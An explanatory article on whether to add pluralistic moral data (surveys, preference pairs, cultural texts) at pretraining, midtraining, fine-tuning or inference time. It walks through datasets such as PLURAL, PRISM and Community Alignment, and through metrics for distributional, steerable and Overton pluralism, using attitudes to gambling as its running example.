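# Where in training to add pluralistic moral data: pretraining, midtraining, fine-tuning or after training

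## Training stages, moral data and three kinds of pluralism

Developers train a large language model, a program that predicts text, in stages. They begin with a huge general corpus, move on to smaller and more selective material, and end with examples and judgements of how an assistant should respond. At any stage they can add pluralistic moral data, meaning text, judgements or preferences that record the moral views of several cultures or groups, including where they disagree. They can also leave the training unchanged and put such material in the finished model's prompt. The choice matters because the stages differ in the kind and amount of data they use and in what they train the model to do.

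Gambling is a convenient running example because moral opinion on it differs both between and within countries. According to Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens* (2026), 89% of adults in Indonesia consider gambling morally unacceptable, as do 71% in Italy, but only 29% in the United States. In Japan, 40% call it unacceptable, 29% acceptable and 30% not a moral issue, according to Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026). How should a chatbot answer someone who asks "Is gambling wrong?", and at which stage of training could a developer change that answer?

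### The stages in order

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), many of them from the web, and the training procedure adjusts its weights so that it predicts each next token a little better. Nobody labels the text, and views on gambling enter as a by-product of whatever people have published, such as sermons, casino adverts and forum threads about a brother's debts. A developer who wants more of the Indonesian view can add Indonesian text or give more weight to the Indonesian text already there.

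Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data mixture. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that blends more specialised data (code, maths, text in the form of instructions) with some of the general corpus. The general data keeps the model's coverage broad. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a maths and search model midtrained on about 600 billion tokens, with pretraining data replayed throughout, falling from 13% of the mixture to 9%. Documents that explain how Indonesians, Italians and Americans reason about gambling would fit naturally at this stage.

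Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with the responses it should give, so the developer has to write or choose an answer to "Is gambling wrong?". In preference optimisation, the data are judgements about which of two answers is better, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model generates responses and a checking program or another model scores them. After post-training, the weights stay fixed. At inference time, when people use the finished model, a developer or user can still paste the Pew figures into the prompt, or a description of the community the answer is for.

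Olmo 3 is a useful example of the stages' relative sizes because the Allen Institute for AI released the data for each one. The figures below come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and describe the version that reasons step by step before answering.

| Stage | Amount of data | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | improves next-token prediction |
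| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | the same, on selected data |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size | the same, with many long documents |
| SFT | about 2.27 million examples | improves prediction of the chosen responses |
| Preference optimisation | 200,000 pairs | favours the better response in each pair |
| Reinforcement learning | roughly 100,000 prompts | raises the score of the model's own responses |

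For the smaller Olmo 3 model, pretraining accounts for about 97.5% of the tokens in the first three rows, and midtraining for under 2%. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists two models with larger midtraining shares. Nemotron-4 used 1 trillion of its 9 trillion tokens for midtraining, and an Apple model had a 1-trillion-token middle stage after 6.3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The share therefore ranges from about 2% to 14% across the three models. The SFT set is harder to compare because many of its examples include long reasoning traces, so counting examples understates the amount of text.

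The stages also overlap more than the table suggests. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) classes four successive blocks of data (6.4, 1.4, 0.22 and 0.14 trillion tokens) as pretraining, and that data already includes instruction examples in SFT format. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture also contains instructions and reasoning traces, included to prepare for post-training. A developer who reports adding moral data "in midtraining" might therefore have added essays or questions with model answers, and there is no reason to assume the two work the same way.

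No training stage is neutral before pluralistic moral data is added. About 72% of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning examples are maths, science and code, and a multilingual collection called Aya supplies about 4%. When Ettinger and colleagues cleaned the set, they removed examples whose reasoning traces reflected Chinese political values. Removing them was a decision about values, even though the team was building a reasoning model and had no pluralistic aim.

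### What the next-token loss teaches

Pretraining and midtraining minimise the same quantity. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, and a model with weights θ, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ)

The loss is the sum, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A position adds almost nothing to the loss if the model confidently predicted the right token, and a lot if it confidently predicted a wrong one.

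Now fix one context c that occurs many times in the corpus, and let q(x | c) be the share of those occurrences in which x comes next. The model's average loss on that context is

− Σₓ q(x | c) log p(x | c) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the corpus, which no change to the model can reduce. KL(q ‖ p) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus shares. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two match exactly. So the best strategy is to reproduce the spread of continuations rather than always pick the most common one.

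Suppose, for example, that passages about Japanese attitudes to gambling continue with "wrong" 40% of the time, "fine" 30% and "not a moral matter" 30%. A model that predicts exactly those shares has an average loss of 1.09 (using natural logarithms). A model that puts 90% on "wrong" and 5% on each of the others has a lower loss when the continuation is "wrong", but its average loss is 1.84 because its loss is much higher the other 60% of the time.

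In *Position*, a paper on what pluralism in AI could mean, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) use this reasoning to suggest training on more text from a population to represent it better. They say only that this "ought to" work, and the caution is warranted. Minimizing the loss teaches the model the distribution of *texts*, and the people who publish their thoughts about gambling are not a random sample of adults. If most of the corpus's sentences about Indonesian morals come from American writers, the model learns what Americans write about Indonesians. The output also depends on the context. An English question that names no country gets the mixture of views found after similar English text, whatever the model has learned from Indonesian pages.

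SFT uses the same formula, but it sums only over the tokens of the response y, with the prompt as context:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

The same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning, except that q is now the distribution of responses the developer chose. If the data contain one approved answer to "Is gambling wrong?", the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer nearly all the probability. If they contain several answers in the proportions of the Japanese survey, the same loss pushes the model toward those proportions. The narrowing that people associate with fine-tuning comes, at least as far as this formula goes, from the choice of responses.

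### Three kinds of pluralism

"More pluralistic" can mean several things, and Sorensen and colleagues separate three of them.

Under Overton pluralism, a single response covers all the reasonable answers to a query, which together form its Overton window. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Asked about gambling, an Overton-pluralistic model might respond, "Many people consider gambling wrong, often on religious grounds or because of what it does to families. Others accept it in moderation, and plenty of people don't regard it as a moral question." Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and choosing badly produces false balance.

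Under steerable pluralism, a model's response should faithfully reflect a specified attribute, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value. Asked whether gambling is wrong and told to answer as a devout Indonesian Muslim who opposes gambling, the model might say, "Yes, it is wrong. My faith forbids it, and I have watched it ruin households." The risk of stereotyping is greater if the prompt leaves out "who opposes gambling", because 11% of Indonesian Muslims told Pew Research Center that gambling is acceptable or not a moral issue.

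A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen reference population is, which can only be seen over many samples. If it is sampled a hundred times on behalf of Japanese adults, about 40 answers should be "unacceptable", about 29 "acceptable" and about 30 "not a moral issue". A researcher piloting a survey wants this, but an ordinary user who receives only "It isn't really a moral issue" may find the answer glib. For a general-purpose chatbot, it is also unclear whose distribution should be the target.

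A model can do well on one of these kinds of pluralism and badly on another. For example, if it gives the careful Overton answer every time, its answers are not spread across the survey's options.

Other developers want to encode a framework defined by experts. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, built about 2,800 SFT examples and 5,400 preference pairs in Arabic and English around Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions, including recognised disagreements between scholars. They state that the data do not represent the distribution of opinion among Muslims. A model that matches a scholarly ruling on gambling, for example, can easily fail to match a poll of believers, and vice versa.

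### Knowing a view, defaulting to it, and voicing it

Three prompts about gambling can get at quite different properties of the same model. "What do most Indonesians think of gambling?" tests knowledge. "Is gambling wrong?", with no perspective named, shows the default. "Answer as an Indonesian who opposes gambling" tests whether the model can voice a view on request. (To speak of a model "holding" a view by default is shorthand for what it outputs. Nothing here depends on whether it believes anything.)

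A model can easily have one of these without the others. It might state the 89% figure correctly and still call gambling a matter of personal choice when nobody mentions Indonesia. It might know the figure and do a poor job of answering as an Indonesian would, because its training data included survey tables but very little of how Indonesians argue. Or a developer might change the model's default answer from "it's a personal choice" to "people disagree, and here is how" without adding any facts about anyone's views.

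Steerable pluralism concerns whether a model can voice a particular perspective when asked. Overton and distributional pluralism mostly concern the model's default, meaning what it says when the prompt names no population, although a prompt can name one for those as well. All three depend on knowledge of different moral views, but that knowledge doesn't guarantee any of them. One stage of training may therefore change the model's knowledge, its ability to voice perspectives or its default without changing the other two. Documents that describe Indonesian attitudes plausibly add knowledge, but they may not change what the model says when the prompt names no country. An SFT example that answers "Is gambling wrong?" acts directly on the default and may teach the model nothing new about Indonesia.

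### Two expectations about where the data belongs

Researchers have opposing intuitions about when in training to add pluralistic moral data. Some think that early training forms a model's dispositions and that later stages select among them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a version of this view from Anthropic, in which a model learns to simulate many different characters during pretraining, and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) states the view more bluntly: "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume." *Positive Alignment* (2026), a position paper on AI that supports human flourishing, argues that moral reasoning and cultural competence emerge and stabilise before any fine-tuning, and that developers should therefore add cross-cultural ethical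 material to the pretraining corpus.

A related claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training" and later training mostly teaches it which format to use. "Knowledge" and "format" have been hard to define. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Under this measure, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes that program short for many hard tasks. If the hypothesis also applies to moral questions about gambling, a brief prompt or a handful of examples should bring out a well-informed Indonesian answer, provided that pretraining included the material. That extension is a guess, since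 the hypothesis concerns capabilities and a default moral stance is not obviously one. Critics also object that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a good deal of fine-tuning, which is hard to explain if later training only brings out what the model already has.

The other camp thinks the later, smaller and more direct stages decide what users see. Sencar and colleagues accept that a pretrained model is not a blank slate, but they hold that post-training shapes behaviour more directly and determines many of the characteristics people associate with an assistant. Scale also supports this case. Their 2,800 SFT examples would make up roughly one example in 800 if added to Olmo 3's SFT set, but only about one token in four million if added to its pretraining corpus, assuming 500 tokens per example. Many developers also have a practical reason to use the later stages, because they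 start from a released model whose pretraining data they cannot change.

Supporters of early intervention concede part of this. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), whose subtitle promises alignment "from token zero", concludes that pretraining can instil values but that post-training is still needed to turn them into behaviour. *Positive Alignment* grants that written constitutions and behavioural specifications counteract the effects of pretraining fairly well. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says developers should attend to human values at every stage. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't help a team with a fixed budget decide which stage to add data to.

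Much of the dispute may disappear once we consider the properties separately. Early training could determine which views a model knows and can express, while late training determines which one it offers by default. The two sides still disagree about views that the pretraining corpus barely contains. Suppose the corpus has almost nothing by Indonesians about gambling. If later stages can only select among views the model already knows, fine-tuning on Indonesian answers should produce a position the model can recite but not defend when a user pushes back or asks about lotteries, card games or online betting. If later stages can build something new, a few thousand good examples should be enough to teach the model a position it can defend.

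## Turning moral disagreement into training data

A developer first needs data that contains a moral view, whether later training can build that view or only select it. Moral disagreement mostly exists as survey answers, conversations, religious rulings and political statements. Someone has to convert these into training examples, and a careless conversion removes the disagreement that made the material worth adding.

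### What the sources record

Surveys have the widest reach. The World Values Survey collects answers to questions about family, religion, work and politics from national samples around the world, and the Integrated Values Survey (IVS) combines it with the European Values Study. The version used for *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a preference data set released in July 2026, has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. It records each person's answers along with details such as age, sex and education. This makes it good evidence of how many people hold a view and who they are, but poor evidence of why they hold it. For example, it does not record why a respondent says that bribery is never justifiable, or whether that respondent would object to a small payment to get a sick child seen by a doctor.

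*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records how 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. Participants first described themselves and their values. Each was then asked to hold two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community. They rated up to four answers to each opening prompt on a slider that recorded scores from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, and every rating links to the participant's profile. People disagreed about which answers were good even across clusters of near-identical prompts, such as the versions of "Does God exist?" asked by seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

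The sample spans 75 countries but skews White, Western and educated, partly because it includes census-matched samples from the UK and the US. Agarwal and colleagues counted nine participants from India, nine from Japan, none from Zimbabwe and one from Brazil, which is too few to estimate Brazilian opinion.

The Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries in more depth. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents its 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a single question. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons, which provides some of the reasons that surveys lack.

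Zhang and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of collecting preferences. Annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown, which normally come from language models that resemble each other. If someone grieving wants religious comfort and all the answers are secular, their choice only shows which secular answer they minded least. When the team sampled four answers to an everyday prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed "survival" values (an emphasis on economic and physical security) only 30% of the time. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single response raised those figures to 60% and 53%.

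More varied candidate answers made a large difference to training. The team fine-tuned models toward particular values using PRISM's prompts, with a GPT-4o-based judge picking the preferred answers. Models tuned on ordinary candidates beat the originals about half the time, no better than chance, while those tuned on the more varied candidates won roughly 70–90% of the time. The same judge scored the results, so the experiment shows that candidate answers limit what a model can learn, but it is only weak evidence of whether people would like the new answers.

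Texts from moral traditions, such as scriptures, rulings and commentaries, have a different strength in their long arguments. But as with the Islamic data set by Sencar and colleagues, a developer can't tell from them how many believers agree.

Official and campaigning texts have the same gap. *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) contains 699 statements about immigration, LGBTQI rights, disability rights, social welfare and surrogacy, in five languages and nine national contexts. Its sources include governments, rights groups and news agencies, and range from the German far-right party AfD to the Italian LGBTQI organisation Arcigay. Five of the researchers, all White and based in the US, the UK or the EU, labelled the values in each statement using categories drawn from international human rights documents. An argument from duty or religious law would not fit those labels well.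 The corpus is also a test set for how models respond to contested statements, so a developer who trained on it would gain very little text and could no longer use it to test the model.

### One survey item in four formats

Suppose a survey asks adults in some country whether gambling is morally acceptable, and 60% say no while 40% say yes. The table below shows that result written as training data for each stage.

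| Where the data goes | The item written out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining or midtraining | A document: "Six in ten adults in the country consider gambling morally unacceptable, and four in ten consider it acceptable. Opponents often mention debts that a husband or wife discovered too late. Many of the others buy a lottery ticket every week and see no harm in it." |
| SFT | The prompt "Is gambling wrong?" with the response "Yes. It takes money from people who can't afford to lose it, and their families suffer too." |
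| Preference optimisation | The same prompt with that response marked as preferred, and this one as rejected: "No. Adults can spend their money as they like, and most people who gamble do it for fun." |
| Inference time | An instruction placed before the user's question: "In this user's country, 60% of adults consider gambling morally unacceptable and 40% consider it acceptable. Take both views into account." |

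The document keeps the most information, because it has room for the percentages and for both sides' reasons. But the survey contained no reasons, so the writer made up the debts and the lottery tickets, and a language model writing such a document may fall back on stereotypes. The document also doesn't show how an assistant should reply, so training on it may teach the model about the split without changing its default answer.

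A developer could instead write ten personal essays, six opposing gambling and four accepting it. The split then exists only in the ratio of essays. If a quality filter later removes three religious essays, the ratio changes and nobody reading the rest would notice.

The single SFT demonstration omits the country's 60/40 split, and it would look the same if 99% of the population had opposed gambling. Because the data contains only one approved answer, training pushes the model toward saying "Yes" every time instead of reflecting the split.

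Keeping only the majority answer to each survey item can remove minority views from a whole data set. If 1,000 items all split 60/40 and each becomes one demonstration of the majority answer, the training examples include none of the minority answers, which made up 40% of the survey responses.

There are two ways to fix this, and they produce different models. One is to write several responses to the same prompt, six saying "Yes" and four saying "No", which suits distributional pluralism. The other is to write a single response that describes the disagreement, which suits Overton pluralism.

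A preference pair at least contains both views, although it labels one of them as the answer to avoid. A respondent from the 40% would swap the two labels. If ten people judge the pair and the developer keeps only the majority's verdict, the four dissenting judgements disappear, as they do in SFT. Keeping all ten preserves the split, though training on pooled preferences still tends to favour the majority. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives some evidence against discarding dissent. Preserving disagreement between raters reduced toxicity roughly 53% more than majority voting did, and rating on a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a binary choice. However, toxicity is only loosely related to moral opinion.

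A preference label also doesn't record what the person liked about the response. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM participants gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that ended with a question, and lower scores to refusals. These and similar features explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. Still, an annotator might prefer the anti-gambling response because it is better written.

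The prompt instruction preserves the percentages exactly and requires no training. But it works only in conversations where someone supplies it, and the model has to draw the reasons on each side from what it already learned. "Take both views into account" is also vague, because a model could follow it by giving either a balanced summary or a hedged "probably".

### PLURAL: from survey answers to preference pairs

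PLURAL is a large-scale version of the third format. Agarwal and colleagues first cut the IVS's 59 groups of questions to 41. They kept those about how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. They dropped perceptions of fact, such as whether an election was rigged, and foundational beliefs, such as belief in God. Two coders agreed on 79.7% of the groups before the team settled the rest. The filter is a sensible way to find moral views, but it also removes the religious beliefs that often support them.

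Next they drew 100 respondents from each country, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. Generation then took two steps:

1. A language model received one respondent's demographic details and their answers to one group of questions. It wrote five "triplets", each with a realistic question the person might ask a chatbot, a preferred answer based on the survey response and a dispreferred answer contrary to it. The prompt told the model to "take sides" and not to sound neutral.
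2. A model then expanded each answer into a full response, with instructions to maintain the position and make it convincing.

In one triplet, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer tells the worker to stay out of it and report the conditions through official channels. The method is meant to produce triplets like this one, which don't resemble survey questions. However, "take sides" can turn a lukewarm survey answer into a firm argument, so the data preserve the direction of someone's view better than its strength.

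This process preserves a 60/40 split between respondents, with about 60 of the 100 producing triplets that favour one side and 40 the other. But each respondent gets different scenarios, so the opposing preferences are seldom about the same question. In a manual check of 50 triplets, 78% mentioned demographic details. A model might therefore learn to give older villagers one kind of answer and young city-dwellers another, without learning that older villagers also disagree with each other.

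The figures for the size of the release don't quite match. At five triplets per person for each of 41 question groups, 100 people produce 20,500 triplets per country. The abstract's figure of about 500,000 triplets from 25 countries matches that rate, but the list of released countries has only 20, which would produce about 410,000.

The generated text preserved national differences found in the survey. The team tested this with 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. To represent each respondent's values, they converted the preferred and dispreferred answers into numerical vectors, subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences. A simple classifier used these averages to predict the respondent's country. It was right at least 78% of the time with either the survey answers or the generated text, compared with 20% for random guessing.

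For differences within countries, they measured how far apart respondents were in the survey and in the generated data, and compared the distances. They concluded that PLURAL preserves the original diversity. This is weaker evidence than the country test because it compares only the overall spread. The distances could match just as well if the generating model had mixed up which respondent held which view. The manual check helps rule this out, since 98% of the 50 triplets matched the direction of the respondent's answer. There were a few oddities, including a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

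To see whether a model could learn from the data, the researchers trained an add-on to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of the five countries, using about 18,000 triplets per country. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They compared the models' answers with national scores from GLOBE, a separate study of cultural values, so the models were not trained and tested on the same survey. A language model rated 900 answers from each model on nine cultural dimensions, using a scale from 1 to 7. The error is the average distance between these ratings and the country's GLOBE scores.

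The headline reduction of 27.7% is for India, where the error fell from 1.304 to 0.943. The baseline is the unmodified Llama model with a prompt that doesn't mention India. Japan had the smallest reduction, at 15.7%, and the reductions for all five countries were statistically significant. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, so the gain doesn't come only from naming the country. The gain was smaller on other models, such as two Qwen models that improved by 6.7% and 6.0% for Brazil.

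In one nearly matched control, the researchers used the same process to generate triplets from invented Indian personas instead of real survey respondents, and trained on about 5,000 triplets of each kind. Training on the persona-based triplets reduced the error by 7.0%, while training on the survey-based triplets reduced it by 18.1%. So some of the improvement comes from training on this kind of advice at all, but more of it comes from the survey answers.

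The 176 human evaluators were split between two comparisons. In the first, 104 people from India, Brazil and Japan judged whether answers from the PLURAL model or the original Llama were more typical of values in their country. The estimated probability of choosing PLURAL was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where it was not significantly above chance. The other 72 evaluators, from India and Brazil, compared PLURAL with a model trained on Community Alignment. Indian evaluators favored PLURAL (0.62), but the overall figure of 0.57 was not significant. The Indian and Brazilian evaluators were mostly men under 30, and they were judging what their compatriots think, which is hard to do.

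Although each of the five models moved toward its own country, they differed from one another much less than the countries did. The average distance between the real GLOBE profiles was 0.494, but between the trained models it was 0.089, about 18% as large. SFT on the preferred answers retained 23% of the distance after one pass through the data and 30% after two, so the data contained national differences that DPO had failed to transfer. The test also used each country's average as its target, so even if training had entirely lost the disagreement within India that PLURAL carefully sampled, the test would not have detected it.

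### How much cultural data the stages already contain

Moral data is added to whatever data a training stage already uses. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, June 2026) audited 5.6 million items from ten data sets. More than half of the items are user conversations from a collection called ShareLM. A language model, Command A, labelled each item as cultural or not, and sorted the cultural ones into knowledge, preferences, social dynamics, bias and a general category.

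| Data set | Use | Items labelled | Share marked cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | SFT | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference optimisation | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | SFT for reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya | SFT, written by volunteers in many languages | 134,000 | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preference optimisation | 8,010 | 50.3% |
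| ShareLM | User conversations | 2.91 million | 23.9% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a funnel in which cultural content shrinks from one stage to the next. They argue that prompting and other late fixes therefore rely on knowledge that the model may have lost or never acquired. Several features of the audit make the drop from CulturaX to the common post-training sets look larger than it is.

The biggest limitation is that the labelling model read whole documents from CulturaX but only the user's side of the post-training examples. Longer texts have more chances to mention something cultural. Suppose that one sentence in 20 contains a cultural reference, in web pages and prompts alike. A page of 20 sentences then has a 64% chance of containing at least one, and a two-sentence prompt has about a 10% chance. This difference, which comes from length alone, is close to the gap between CulturaX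 and Dolci. Length probably doesn't explain all of the real gap, but the audit can't separate its effect from a difference in content. The researchers also assumed that a cultural prompt will get a cultural response, which is reasonable, but a prompt with no cultural reference, such as "What should I say at a funeral?", can get one too.

The team sampled up to 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each other language, so Amharic counts as much as Spanish. The 65% figure describes this sample, and the share could be quite different in the corpus as a developer would use it. The team also left out Dolci's coding and tool-use sections, which contain little cultural content, so the true share for Dolci is probably below 12%.

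Three people labelled a set of Aya prompts in each of seven languages or scripts, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On the culture label, agreement between the humans ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. Agreement between the model and the human majority was 0.11 for traditional Chinese, 0.27 for English and 0.61 for Hindi. These numbers are low, though people may agree more on whether an item is cultural than on which category it belongs to. The human check covered no web documents.

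The cultural share rises from 12.1% in Dolci to 17.9% in UltraFeedback, so it does not fall at every step. The paper says that preference data contains less culture than SFT data, which is true of the number of cultural items because UltraFeedback is much smaller. Most of the difference in shares comes from maths, which makes up 42% of the labelled Dolci prompts and 4% of UltraFeedback's. Without the maths prompts, the cultural share is between 18% and 19% in both. OpenThoughts is 89% maths, which helps explain its cultural share of 0.8%. Aya, at 68%, shows that SFT data can be as cultural as web text when people set out to make it so.

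The label "cultural" is also too broad for moral data. It covers a sum about the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees and almost all translation requests (94.6%). Knowledge and general are the largest categories in every data set, while moral and political attitudes fall under preferences. The audit suggests that popular post-training sets contain a lot of maths and little explicit culture, but it doesn't measure how much moral disagreement models are trained on at each stage.

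Sahu and colleagues also tested whether the labels could improve training. They translated 50,000 Dolci prompts into 66 languages to make 3.1 million examples for Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. When they trained the finished model further on only the cultural examples, about 15% of the total, its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on NormAd, which tests whether a model can judge if behaviour in a short story is socially acceptable in a given country. Its accuracy on a maths test fell by 5 points.

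Adding the labels to the text seemed to work better. The team trained the base model on all 3.1 million examples, with labels attached to the prompts and responses, and compared it with a model trained on the same examples without labels. The labels raised NormAd accuracy from 65.4% to 73.4%, but lowered it from 68.6% to 64.7% when the model reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. The labels also gave each example's subject, task, language and location, and no run used the culture label alone, so its separate effect is unknown. Each figure comes from a single run.

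## Measuring whether a model became more pluralistic

The NormAd accuracy in the labelling experiment measures whether a model knows what people in a country find acceptable. A model could score 100% on it and still give everyone an American answer whenever the prompt names no country. To find out whether added data made a model more pluralistic, a developer has to decide which kind of pluralism the data was meant to increase and use a test that measures that kind.

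The developer also has to decide whose answers the model should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, distinguishes between whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups. A model can match the answers of Indonesian adults overall but be badly wrong about those of Indonesian women under 30, even if both sets of answers come from the same poll.

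### Distance from a population's answers

A test of distributional pluralism compares two sets of percentages. For a question with fixed answers, let P(y) be the share of the model's sampled responses that give answer y, and Q(y) the share of people who give it. The total variation distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over the answers y

It runs from 0, when the two match exactly, to 1, when they have no answer in common. It equals the share of the model's responses that would have to change to match the people. (The half is there because each misplaced response counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus.)

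Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a miss, ignoring its direction. If the human figures for n countries are h₁ to hₙ and the model's are m₁ to mₙ, then

MAE = (1/n) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

The error that Agarwal and colleagues measured against GLOBE was an average of this kind.

Suppose 60% of adults in country A and 20% in country B answer yes to "Is gambling wrong?" The countries are the same size, and the model outputs "yes" 40% of the time whichever country the prompt names.

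| Target | People who say yes | Model | TV distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pooled | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Country A | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Country B | 20% | 40% | 0.20 |

The model matches the pooled population exactly but is 20 points off for each country. A developer who published only the first row would report a perfect score for a model that has learned nothing about how the two countries differ.

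Country-by-country errors are better, but they don't show whether a model understates or exaggerates the differences between countries. A second model that answers yes 80% of the time for A and never for B also has an MAE of 20 points. The real difference between the countries is 40 points, but the first model shows no difference and the second shows 80 points. To tell the two models apart, the developer has to report the gap between countries as well as the error.

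Researchers repeatedly find that models fail through erasure. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared model outputs with national scores on six cultural dimensions and found that the outputs for all countries clustered near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension. The models trained on PLURAL had a milder version of the problem.

A small distance can also hide the loss of a minority answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The TV distance is only 0.10, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. They recommend checking rare answers separately.

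Finally, both sets of percentages are estimates. If a model's true rate is 40%, an estimate from 100 samples will typically be off by about 4 points by chance. A poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A fall in TV distance from 0.20 to 0.17 on one question is therefore weak evidence of a real change, though the same fall averaged over 200 questions might be strong evidence.

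### Voicing each of two opposed views

To measure steerable pluralism, the developer asks the model the same question under two opposed instructions, such as "Answer as an Indonesian who opposes gambling" and "Answer as an Indonesian who accepts it". Both are necessary because a model that always condemns gambling would pass the first test without following the instruction. If the model succeeds 95% of the time when told to oppose gambling and 40% of the time when told to accept it, the 40% is the figure to report, because the average of 67.5% makes the model look more flexible than it is.

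When the instruction names a population instead of a position, the target is that population's answers. Wu and Bodhwani measure success as

Δ = D(default, people) − D(steered, people)

where D is a distance such as TV. The result is positive only if the instruction brought the model closer to the people it named. Take country B again, where 20% say yes and the model's default is 40%. Told that the user is from B, the model drops to 0%. Its answers moved by 40 points, but the distance was 0.20 before and is 0.20 now, so Δ is zero. The model swapped a bland answer for a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani also suggest including questions on which groups hardly differ, where a good model's answers should stay about the same.

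### Coverage, and asking the people concerned

An Overton test begins with a list of the views people hold on a question. Coverage is the share of those views that appear in the model's response. Validity is the share of the views in the response that are on the list. A test needs both, because a model can raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, including some nobody holds.

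Someone still has to decide what the views are and whether a response represents them well. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the public make both decisions. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the census, and gave each person three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' responses represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a response as covering a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4.

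The eight models covered 35% to 41% of the views on average. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight responses represented it raised the figure to only 69%. The score treats all views equally, which can seem harsh. For example, there were six views on gun control, so a response that reflected two of them would score 0.33, even though about 66% of participants held one of those two. The researchers therefore also report a score that weights each view by how many people hold it.

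*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* tested models against real crowd discussions and found that they covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. An Overton test should therefore include prompts in which the user takes a side.

The participants' ratings are a good example of how to have the people concerned test a model, but Americans can't judge whether a response represents Indonesians. A developer who added Indonesian data would have to recruit Indonesians and show them responses from the models with and without the data, in random order and without saying which model wrote which. Raters who know that a model was "trained on Indonesian values" may rate it higher for that reason. The PLURAL evaluation asked people what is typical of their country, but it is better to ask them about their own views.

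A model can score perfectly on coverage and still fail on distribution. Suppose a model in country A is asked "Is gambling wrong?" a hundred times and always gives some version of "Many people think so because of the debts, and many others see it as harmless fun." Every response covers both views, so its Overton score is 1. To match the distribution in country A, 60 responses should have said yes and 40 no, but none said either. If "both" counts as a third kind of answer, the TV distance is ½(0.6 + 0.4 + 1) = 1, the worst possible. If each response instead counts as half a yes and half a no, the model scores 50% yes, which is only 10 points off for A and 30 off for B. The developer has to choose the scoring rule before seeing any results.

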